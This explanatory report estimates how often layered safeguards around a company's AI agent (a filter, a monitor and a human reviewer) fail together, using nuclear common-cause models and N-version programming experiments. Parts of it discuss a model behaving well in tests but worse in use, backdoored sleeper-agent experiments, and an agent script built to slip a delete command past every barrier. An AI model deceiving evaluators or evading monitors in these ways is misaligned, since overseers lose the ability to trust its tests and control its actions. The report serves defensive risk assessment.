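| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Yes |

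The techniques that developers can most easily afford fail under almost the same conditions. Every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so adding either of them to human feedback covers none of its weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to two features that the techniques share. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and all three assume that a supervisor can judge an answer more easily than produce it.

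Dung and Mai find the combination of debate and representation engineering most promising. Debate may expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. They say that the pair prevents almost all the failure modes. Their analysis marks representation engineering as vulnerable to both early deception and dangerous generalisation, although their discussion describes it as vulnerable only to the first. If researchers use representation engineering in training, it might teach a model to deceive more effectively. Debate is also vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so the pair leaves that condition uncovered. If developers leave out debate because it is too expensive, early deception is uncovered as well.

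By the same marks, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure mode. This is a weak reason to rely on the pair, because Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods, and Dung and Mai say it would take substantial research to learn whether it is compatible with present techniques. They also expect private laboratories to avoid it because of its cost, and suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue it.

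The marks are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. They assign no probabilities to the conditions or to the failures that the conditions might cause. A condition counts as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could mean 2% or 80%. Representation engineering has two clear weaknesses and debate has five, but representation engineering could still be less reliable if early deception is common.

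Some marks have weak support. Dung and Mai mark AI feedback as vulnerable to a capability jump partly because they knew of no demonstration that it works when the rater is much weaker than the model in training. The paper is inconsistent about other marks. Its summary table lists the effect of a capability jump on Scientist AI as unclear, but the text calls such a jump a failure mode. The discussion excludes iterated amplification from the techniques that early deception threatens, although the paper says earlier that it may be prone to deception and collusion. The analysis is most useful as a list of root causes to check against a particular set of barriers, and an assessor should not use a count of the marks as a measure of risk.

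### When the assessed model is the shared cause

Unlike the other conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation can also corrupt the evidence that an assessor uses. In both cases, a model behaves well in the situations its developers create but differently in real use. Dangerous generalisation may happen simply because real use differs from training, whereas a deceptive model distinguishes tests from real use and adjusts its behaviour.

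A language model acts on whatever information it receives, and that information can include signs that it is being tested. Hardware has no real counterpart to this. A pump may face harsher conditions in an emergency than in a test, which is a familiar problem with familiar remedies, but nothing in the pump responds to the fact that it is being tested.

If the company's agent behaved in this way, several kinds of evidence would be misleading at once. Evaluations would show few harmful proposals, so the company would underestimate the number of demands. The monitor's miss rate could again be lower in tests than in use. Training would reward the good behaviour that the trainers saw and leave the behaviour they didn't see uncorrected. The company might then treat these results as three independent reasons for confidence, although one property of the model had produced all of them.

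Suppose the agent makes 100 harmful proposals a year in trials but 1,000 in real use, and the monitor misses 50% of the real ones instead of 5%. With the filter and the reviewer unchanged, the expected number of harmful events is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02, or one a year, compared with the company's estimate of one a century.

It is uncertain how likely this is. Dung and Mai describe early deception as a hypothesis with tentative empirical support. They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, did not remove this hidden flaw even in combination. Because the flaw was put there deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often such flaws arise by themselves, but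 it does show that several remedies can fail together against a single property of a model.

As with a misclassification that the agent and the monitor share, the assessor can enter "the model behaves worse in use than in tests" as a single event, but its probability is hard to estimate. If the model would pass the tests whether or not the event is true, passing any number of them should not change the estimate. The assessor needs evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as the database's own record of what was deleted during real use. That record is of little help before deployment, or when the harm would be too severe to wait for.

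The company can also choose barriers that work the same way in a test and in real use. For example, it can deny the agent's account permission to delete more than ten records a day. Checking that this limit works takes the same effort in both settings.

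## Calculating the risk when a cause is shared

The fault tree already includes the shared causes that the search identified, such as the company's gateway, as events with their own probabilities. To calculate the risk, the assessor accounts for any shared causes that the search missed with a parameter, such as the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant counterparts.

Modelling a shared cause as an explicit event lets the analyst see which repair would help and account for a cause that affects only two of three barriers. But the analyst has to know roughly how often the cause occurs. A parameter for shared failures is useful when components fail together more often than they would by chance, for reasons too varied to list.

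In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues apply this distinction to digital control systems in nuclear plants. They class the joint failure of redundant copies of the same software as a common-cause failure in the usual sense, but want analysts to model the dependency explicitly when one faulty control system disables several other components. The company's gateway resembles the faulty control system, while three copies of its monitor would resemble the redundant software.

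Counting the same cause under both methods inflates the result. Suppose the company runs three copies of its monitor behind the gateway and tests them on 1,000 harmful commands. All three copies miss 14 commands, 10 because the gateway cut the copies off and 4 for unknown reasons. If the gateway has its own event, with a probability of 0.010, the parameter should be based only on the other 4 commands, which gives 0.004. An analyst who adds the gateway event but bases the parameter on all 14 commands gets a total of 0.024 instead of 0.014.

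### The beta factor

Leave the gateway aside, and suppose that a command gets through only if all three copies miss it. Each copy misses 5% of harmful commands. The beta-factor model divides each copy's misses into those that all its partners share and those that are its own. If *m* is the miss rate and β the shared fraction, a copy misses through a shared cause with probability β*m* and through a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)*m*. All three miss if the shared cause occurs or if three separate causes coincide:

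joint miss rate ≈ β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)³

The result is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare cases when both happen. With β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.005 and the independent term is 0.00009, for a total of about 0.0051. Independent copies would have a joint miss rate of 0.05³, or 0.000125, about a fortieth of that total.

Extra copies reduce only the smaller term. The joint miss rate is about 0.0070 with two copies and 0.0051 with three, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.005. With three copies, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the rate to about 0.0026, a much larger improvement than adding a fourth copy.

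The value of 0.1 is a cautious figure for hardware, and the 1988 nuclear guide suggests it for screening, but it could be far too low for software. Two pumps of the same model differ in their wear and bearings, whereas copies of a monitor run the same program. Given the same command and settings, the copies will usually return the same answer, and any difference comes from randomness in how the model produces its output. If β were 0.9, three copies together would miss 4.5% of harmful commands, hardly better than one copy alone. An assessor who sees three instances of one monitor should therefore start from a β close to 1 and lower it only with evidence.

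### When only some of the copies fail

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component in a group or none. Real causes often disable only some, and the alpha-factor model allows for that. Ma and colleagues define the alpha factor α*ₖ* as the number of failure events that disabled exactly *k* components of a group, divided by the total number of failure events. Analysts count these events in plant records, which takes judgement when a report is vague.

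Suppose the alphas for three copies of the monitor are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Then of 100 events in which at least one copy missed a command, 90 involved only one copy, 7 involved two and 3 involved all three. To turn these fractions into probabilities, the analyst needs to know how the testers found the misses, because the method affects how often a shared miss appears in the record.

In staggered testing, the testers try one copy at a time and check the others only if that copy misses. Each record starts with the copy on test, so a copy takes part in an event of size *k* with probability α*ₖm*. The *k* − 1 partners in that event could be any of the other copies, and the model treats every choice of partners as equally likely. In a group of *n* copies, the probability that a particular set of *k* copies misses, and no others, is therefore

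*qₖ* = α*ₖm* ÷ C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 partners from the other *n* − 1 copies. For the three monitors, a particular copy misses alone with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A particular pair misses with probability 0.07 × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.00175, and all three miss through one cause with probability 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015.

All three can also miss if three separate causes coincide, or if one cause defeats a pair while another defeats the remaining copy, which can happen in three ways:

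joint miss rate ≈ 0.045³ + 3 × 0.045 × 0.00175 + 0.0015 ≈ 0.0018

In non-staggered testing, the testers run every copy on the same command at the same time. One event that defeats three copies then adds three misses to the record, one for each copy. The 100 events contain 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 misses, and 9 of those, about 8%, come from events that defeated all three copies. The formula weights each alpha accordingly:

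*qₖ* = *k*α*ₖm* ÷ (α*ₜ* × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)), where α*ₜ* = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + *n*α*ₙ*

Here α*ₜ* is 1.13 and the joint miss rate is about 0.0044, more than twice the staggered result from the same alphas. Software testers would normally run all the copies on the same commands, so tests of AI barriers usually call for the non-staggered formula. If the testers have kept the results for each command, they can also count the joint misses directly, and need the model only to predict what would happen with a different miss rate or number of copies.

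In the staggered example, a tenth of each copy's misses are also shared, but only 30% of the shared misses reach all three copies. The beta-factor model assumes that all of them do, so it gives 0.0051 where the alpha-factor model gives 0.0018.

The Multiple Greek Letter model, which Ma and colleagues name alongside the alpha-factor model as one of the main approaches in nuclear PRA, uses these same fractions directly. Its beta is 0.1, the fraction of a copy's misses that at least one partner shares. Its next parameter is 0.3, the fraction of those shared misses that also reach a second partner. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 gives 0.0015 again. Larger groups need one more parameter for each extra component. The alphas have the advantage that analysts can calculate them directly from counts of events.

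Shock models treat the shared cause as a shock that strikes the whole group, after which each component fails with some probability. Suppose that 1% of harmful commands have unusual wording, and that each copy has a 50% chance of missing such a command, independently of the others. All three copies then miss 0.01 × 0.5³, or 0.00125, of all harmful commands this way, and ten copies would all miss about 0.00001. Engineers call this a non-lethal shock. A lethal shock, such as a stolen password that turns off every copy, always defeats all of them, however many there are. An assessor can therefore decide whether more copies are worth buying by judging which kind of shock is more likely.

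### Values from nuclear plants and a scoring method

Ma and colleagues report an α₂ of 0.0107 for two electric pumps that should start on demand, based on American plant data from 2006 to 2020. This means that about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. Bui and colleagues give a current industry value of 0.0138 for emergency diesel generators, or about one event in 72.

An alpha of about 1% raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the individual barriers are more reliable. If each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two independent pumps would both fail once in a million. With α₂ at 0.0107 and staggered testing, they both fail about 12 times in a million. For two monitors that each miss 5%, the same alpha would raise the joint miss rate only from 0.0025 to 0.0030, because the monitors would already miss the same command by chance fairly often.

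The values vary by cause. For the pumps, α₂ is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human actions and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as heat or vibration. Each is a fraction of the failures from that cause alone. All three exceed the overall value of 0.0107 because the overall value also includes failures from causes that seldom spread, such as wear inside one pump.

Component type also matters. To estimate alphas, analysts start from a general estimate and adjust it to the data for a particular component. Ma and colleagues found that starting estimates made separately for each type were about two to three times higher than the general one for strainers, and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators. Given the difference between strainers and pumps, there is little reason to use a value from either for a language model.

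Bui and colleagues show how to combine such data with a model of one specific cause. Their simulation of the cracked fitting gave an α₂ of about 0.0023. Only one of the 52 generator failures in the historical database came from that fitting, so they weighted the simulated value by 1/52 and kept 0.0138 for the other 51, which gives a combined value of about 0.0136. The simulated value replaces the fitting's share of the old estimate, so that cause isn't counted twice.

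Engineers without enough failure records can use the scoring method in Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They complete a checklist about a pair of redundant channels, with questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design, complexity, analysis of past failures, maintenance procedures, training and control of the environment. Each favourable answer adds points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor, from 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Frequent automatic self-tests can justify a lower beta factor for the faults they detect, because they may reveal a fault in one channel before its cause reaches the other.

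The method gives credit for defences that engineers can inspect, and two assessors can compare their scores line by line. But the checklist covers hardware, and its points reflect engineering judgement. A filter and a monitor could score well for having separate power supplies and rooms and still miss the same commands because both were based on the same policy document. A similar checklist for AI barriers could cover base models, policy text and update schedules, but somebody would first have to show that higher scores go with fewer joint misses.

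### Why the parameters do not fit the company's barriers

All these parameters assume that the components in a group are alike, so the formulas contain only one miss rate. The company's filter, monitor and reviewer have miss rates of 10%, 5% and 2%. If β is 0.1, the probability of the shared cause is 1% when calculated from the filter's miss rate, 0.5% from the monitor's and 0.2% from the reviewer's. An event that defeats all three must have one probability, so no single β fits all three barriers.

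The alpha-factor formulas also assume that every pair of components is equally likely to fail together, but in the company's system the filter and the monitor share a gateway that the reviewer does not use. The nuclear industry's values come from decades of records. Bui and colleagues warn that parametric models become especially problematic for new reactor designs with little or no operating experience, and the company's AI agent, installed last spring, has a similarly short record.

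### Limits that hold for any barriers

Some results hold even if the barriers are not similar. In *SAGE*, a proposed set of controls for high-risk uses of generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) proves several of these results for systems in which harm occurs only if every detector misses.

One of them is the rule that the joint miss rate never exceeds that of the best barrier, because whenever all the barriers miss, the best one has missed too. For the company, the limit is the reviewer's 2%, or two harmful events a year, which is 200 times the independent figure. A joint test of any two barriers tightens the limit. Once the gateway is taken into account, the filter and the monitor both miss the same 1.36% of commands, so the share that all three barriers miss cannot be higher.

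For two barriers, the joint miss rate follows exactly from their miss rates and the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the barriers miss independently, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same demands. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation, then

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

This comes from the definition of correlation. Each barrier scores 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't, so the joint miss rate is the average product of the two scores. Subtracting *m*₁*m*₂ from that rate gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations (the square root above) gives ρ.

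For the filter and the monitor, the square root is about 0.065. The gateway raises their joint miss rate from 0.5% to 1.36%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.13. That correlation nearly triples the joint rate, though many people would call it weak. The monitor misses 5% of commands, so the joint rate cannot exceed 5% and the correlation cannot exceed about 0.69. A correlation of 0.8, entered as a pessimistic guess, would therefore be impossible for these two barriers.

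Three barriers can fail together more often than independence would predict, even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose barriers A and B each miss half of all demands, independently, and barrier C misses exactly when A and B both miss or both succeed. Any two of the three are uncorrelated. But C misses whenever A and B both miss, so all three miss a quarter of demands, twice the eighth that independence would give. The example is artificial, but it shows why low pairwise correlations do not justify multiplying three miss rates.

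### Adding a shared-cause probability

Eslamimehr's most useful result for an assessor adds one quantity to the independent calculation. The shared-cause probability, γ, is the probability per demand of a state in which every barrier fails together. Outside that state, the barriers are assumed to miss independently, with miss rates of at most *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. Then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

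The proof splits the demands into two groups. A fraction γ occur in the shared state, where at worst every barrier misses every time, so these contribute at most γ. The remaining 1 − γ occur outside it, where the barriers are independent and the analyst can multiply their miss rates. Adding the two contributions gives the result. The beta-factor model has the same structure, with γ equal to β*m*, but Eslamimehr's formula lets each barrier have its own miss rate and needs no history of similar components.

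Suppose γ is 0.002 for the company. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 0.0021 per demand, which is 21 times the rate if the barriers failed independently. With 100 demands a year, that gives 0.21 harmful events a year, or about one every five years instead of one a century. The miss rates of 10%, 5% and 2% come from all demands, so they already include misses in the shared state. This double counting slightly overstates the risk, but correcting it would lower the result by less than 1%.

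The table shows what various improvements would achieve.

| Change | Joint miss rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00210 | 0.210 |
| Halve the reviewer's miss rate | 0.00205 | 0.205 |
| Add a barrier that misses 10%, and always misses in the shared state | 0.00201 | 0.201 |
| Halve γ | 0.00110 | 0.110 |
| Add a barrier that misses 10%, and that the shared cause cannot reach | 0.00021 | 0.021 |

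Halving the reviewer's miss rate, which might require twice the staff, lowers the risk by about 2%, while halving γ lowers it by about 48%. The two added barriers work equally well in ordinary use, but the one that the shared cause does not affect lowers the risk by 90%, and the other lowers it by about 4%.

Eslamimehr concludes that if γ is larger than the target, no improvement in the individual miss rates can prove that the system meets it. Suppose the company will accept 0.05 harmful events a year, or 0.0005 per demand. With γ at 0.002, the company could not prove that it meets this target even if the barriers worked perfectly outside the shared state. If it reduced γ to 0.0003, the product of the miss rates could be at most about 0.0002, so the present 0.0001 would be low enough. The true risk could still be below the target when γ is above it, since some barriers may work some of the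 time in the shared state, but the company would need to show that separately.

The formula's accuracy depends on two assumptions. One is the value of γ, which the company cannot easily observe because, at 0.002 and 100 demands a year, it would meet the shared state only about once in five years. Eslamimehr treats γ as an input that developers should measure through exercises such as deliberate attacks on the system. The experiments in *SAGE* do not supply a value, because they compare how ten language models respond to harmful and harmless requests and do not test how often several barriers miss the same request.

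The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently outside the shared state. This is false if a cause affects only two barriers, or if some commands are somewhat harder than usual for every barrier. The company should therefore keep the gateway as an explicit event. With the gateway in the tree, the three barriers miss about 0.00027 of commands outside the shared state, and the total becomes 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.00027, or about 0.0023. The explicit event accounts for the cause that affects only some barriers, and γ covers causes that could defeat all three, so the company must not include gateway incidents in its estimate of γ.

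### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent all of these arrangements. It is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of its direct causes. Analysts multiply the matching table entries to find the probability of each complete outcome, then add the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. The network can include different kinds of barriers, and causes that make a miss more likely but not certain.

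Suppose all three of the company's barriers are weaker when the safety policy doesn't cover the kind of record that a command would delete or leak. This is the case for 1% of harmful commands, though each barrier still stops some of them.

| Does the policy cover the command? | Probability | Filter misses | Monitor misses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 99% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
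| No | 1% | 90% | 60% | 30% |

Averaged over all commands, the miss rates are still about 10%, 5% and 2%, so testing each barrier separately would give about the same results as before. The probability that all three miss is about 0.00007 when the policy covers the command and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 when it doesn't. Weighting the two rows by 99% and 1% gives a joint miss rate of about 0.0017, which is 17 times the independent figure and comes almost entirely from commands the policy doesn't cover.

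The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the reviewer has approved a harmful command, the probability that the policy omitted that command rises from 1% to about 15%. If all three barriers missed it, the probability is about 96%, so an investigator should read the policy before retraining the reviewer.

Fault trees and Eslamimehr's formula are special cases of this model. If every entry in the bottom row were 100%, the omission would be the shared state and its 1% probability would be γ. If only the filter and the monitor had 100% in that row, and the reviewer had 2% in both rows, the omission would behave like the gateway. An analyst can add more causes, each with its own arrows.

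A network can require many probability estimates. A barrier with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 rows, and the rows that matter most describe rare situations for which few tests exist. Filling in the company's bottom row would require tests on commands that the policy omits. A network with many invented entries can look more rigorous than a single γ while resting on less evidence. For a few barriers with one or two known shared causes, calculating by hand, as above, is usually enough.

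### Testing a shortcut against the limits

Not every published adjustment for dependence respects these limits. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots. Patil considers an attack that escalates gradually over several messages and must get past four of the layers, and estimates from the literature that they miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of such attacks. Independence would give a joint miss rate of 0.00045, or 0.045%. Patil acknowledges that the three automated layers rely on a similar understanding of language and could fail together, and adjusts the figure with this formula:

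joint miss rate = (independent rate)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete correlation). Patil describes the formula as a heuristic and reports joint miss rates of 0.8% when ρ is 0.3, 3.5% when it is 0.5 and 8.2% when it is 0.7.

The 8.2% figure is impossible if the estimates for the layers are right. The last layer, human escalation, misses 5%, so the four layers together cannot miss more than 5%, whatever causes of failure they share. Patil calls the figure pessimistic, but an assessor who used it as a cautious upper estimate would be accepting a number that contradicts the calculation's own inputs.

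The reported figures do not follow from the formula either. If the worst layer is the one that misses 30%, the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. The result then exceeds the 5% limit once ρ is a little above 0.7, and reaches 30% at complete correlation. If the formula uses the 5% layer instead, the results are about 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.2%, and never exceed the limit. The second version is better because complete dependence should leave the system exactly as good as its best barrier.

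Even in the better version, ρ is not a correlation that anyone could measure. For two barriers that each miss 10% and have a measured correlation of 0.5, the exact formula gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, but Patil's gives 3.2%. An analyst who put the measured correlation into Patil's formula would understate the risk by about 40%.

*CivicShield* also gives an upper limit on the joint miss rate, based on how much information the layers share about each input. The limit multiplies the independent rate by a correction that grows with this overlap, which is measured from 0 to 1. Two identical filters have an overlap of 1. If each misses 10% of commands, the limit is about 1.1%, but they miss the same commands, so their joint miss rate is 10%. The limit is therefore about nine times too low when dependence is strongest. The error arises because the correction omits a division by the product of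 the two miss rates, an omission that matters most when those rates are low.

The best-barrier limit can also show whether estimated miss rates fit a measured joint result. Patil simulated four of the layers, including the three automated ones above, on a larger set of harmful scenarios, and together they missed 27.1%. The estimated miss rates for the three automated layers were 30%, 15% and 20%, which would limit the joint rate to at most 15%. Those estimates applied to gradual, multi-message attacks, all of which the simulation detected, while many of the simulated scenarios were single requests from public test sets. The rates evidently do not carry over from one kind of attack to the other, and no allowance for dependence between the layers would have corrected that.

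## Why separately built barriers miss the same cases

The shared causes discussed so far are things like a common gateway, policy document or supplier. Barriers that share only the demands they face can also fail together, because some demands are hard for almost any barrier to catch.

Suppose the company's agent proposes a 400-line maintenance script that assembles its delete command only when it runs. The filter finds no forbidden pattern, the monitor fails to trace what the script does, and the reviewer, on the fortieth approval of the day, skims it. The script would be hard for all three barriers to assess even if the company had bought them from unrelated firms.

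Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how this affects the joint miss rate. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

### The cost of uneven difficulty

Different teams could build many different barriers to the same brief. The difficulty of a demand, θ, is the fraction of those possible barriers that would miss it. A barrier picked at random misses that demand with probability θ. If two teams work without any contact, their barriers both miss it with probability θ².

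The overall miss rate *m* is the average of θ across all demands, and the joint miss rate is the average of θ². The product rule gives *m*², and the gap between the two is the variance of θ. Variance is the average of (θ − *m*)², or, multiplied out, the average of θ² − 2*m*θ + *m*². Since θ averages *m*, this reduces to the average of θ² minus *m*². Therefore

joint miss rate = *m*² + variance of θ

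The variance in difficulty is zero if every demand is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. On average, then, separately built barriers fail independently only if every demand is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 90% of harmful commands are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each barrier misses 2% of the easy commands and 82% of the hard ones, and the barriers' misses are independent within each group. Each barrier then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10% of all harmful commands. Two barriers both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all commands. Three barriers all miss 5.5%, compared with 0.1%.

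The joint rates are so high because the first barrier changes the mix of commands that reach the second. Hard commands are a tenth of all commands but 82% of those the first barrier misses, so the second barrier misses 68% of the commands it receives. About 1.4% of commands would get past even ten barriers of this kind, whereas the product rule gives one in ten billion.

Highly reliable programs can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an assumed population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, but each of the hardest inputs makes a tenth of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the inputs vary this much in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

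With majority voting, adding barriers can even raise the miss rate. Suppose the company limits false alarms by blocking a command only when most of its separately built monitors flag it. Most monitors miss a hard command, so the majority vote usually misses it too. With the miss rates above, three voting monitors miss 9.3% of harmful commands and five miss 9.6%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for inputs that defeat more than half of the programs. If a single flag is enough to block a command, adding a monitor cannot raise the joint miss rate, though it will probably add false alarms.

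The theorem describes an average over all the barriers that teams might have built. It does not prove that the company's filter and monitor are dependent, because two particular barriers may happen to miss entirely different commands. But the company cannot assume that the filter and monitor are independent just because separate teams built them.

### Barriers that find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams produce by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each demand, so the variance becomes a covariance:

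joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the joint miss rate falls below the independent figure.

The table keeps the easy-and-hard example but lets the second barrier have its own hard tenth of the commands.

| Share of the first barrier's hard commands that are also hard for the second | Both miss |
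|---|---|
| All | 6.8% |
| Half | 3.6% |
| A tenth | 1.0% |
| None | 0.36% |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of a tenth, and at that level the pair misses as many cases as two independent barriers would. With any greater overlap, it misses more.

Ghanem gives a condition under which the covariance cannot be negative. The difficulty for both barriers must depend only on one underlying feature, such as a command's length, and neither barrier's job can get easier as that feature increases. A company that wants a negative covariance therefore needs barriers with opposite weaknesses. The fixed limit on records per command could pair well with the monitor. The monitor may fail to follow an obscure script that deletes 50,000 records, which the limit would stop, but it should recognise a plainly worded export of three records, which the limit would allow.

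Littlewood and Miller also worked out how best to allocate methods among versions in some systems that need only one working version, as the company's barriers do. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoided assumptions nobody can check in practice. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar conclusion for hardware, with a component's operating conditions taking the place of difficulty. In theory, deliberately different designs can do better than independent ones, but an assessor can't use either result to determine whether a given pair does.

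Testing and repair can also leave barriers more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses. Suppose the company tests only with easy commands and fixes every miss they reveal. In the example, each barrier's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, while the joint miss rate of two barriers barely moves, from 6.8% to 6.7%. The joint rate was about seven times the product of the separate rates before the repairs and is ten times the product after them.

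### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The theory shows that uneven difficulty would cause joint failures, but not how uneven real tasks are. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) investigated this by giving students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a small anti-missile program. The program had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

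Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the study. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, since a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 accepted programs, 9 from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

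Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs on which two or more programs would fail if their failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

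Every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities, so the students' circumstances do not explain the overlap very well. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

The mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Several programmers had to check whether three points lie on a line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one handled only one of these cases. That omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were on inputs where the first program also failed. Knight and Leveson had cleaned up the specification after an earlier experiment, and they believed none of the common faults came from ambiguity in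 it.

They limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They did not conclude that diversity was useless. They later reported that groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for single programs. Their failure counts imply that the groups would have failed on about 0.1 in 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting therefore removed most failures, but left over thirty times as many as independence would predict.

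### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams from each other. They also said that their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, had produced different results, with few identical faults.

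Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults but had not reported how often programs failed on the same input. Counts of identical faults cannot show how often programs fail together, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own study, some of the faults behind joint failures were in unrelated parts of the code. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ.

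They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which likewise rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Kelly took part in that study, and it used a process closely related to the UCLA one.

Knight and Leveson's position on independence is better supported, because they and the NASA group measured joint failures and their critics did not. The critics' broader claim, that a stricter process would produce fewer joint failures, was plausible but untested, and Knight and Leveson said it needed controlled experiments. Stricter isolation alone does not address the problem Eckhardt and Lee described, since their model already assumes that the teams have no contact.

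### The same test with AI coding agents

Coding agents (AI agents that write software) have made this kind of experiment much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each of 23 combinations of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others failed to produce a usable program.

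| Result | Knight and Leveson, 1986 | Ron and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The coding agents' programs failed less often than the students', and their joint failures were 3.7 times the rate expected under independence, compared with nearly ten times for the students' programs. The test still rejected independence decisively. Ghanem notes that a second 2026 preprint, which repeated the experiment with coding agents, also found substantial joint failure.

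Changing the agent or the programming language helped little. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. Among pairs from different agents, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same agent. Among pairs in different languages, the proportion was also 55%.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the triangle is long and flat, a smaller circle can contain it, so those programs gave the wrong answer. Some models from one vendor also failed in borderline cases because the specification didn't say how to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues conclude that the faults came from weaknesses in the specification.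 That explains the angle errors better than the circle errors, because the circle requirement was clear and the programs got the geometry wrong.

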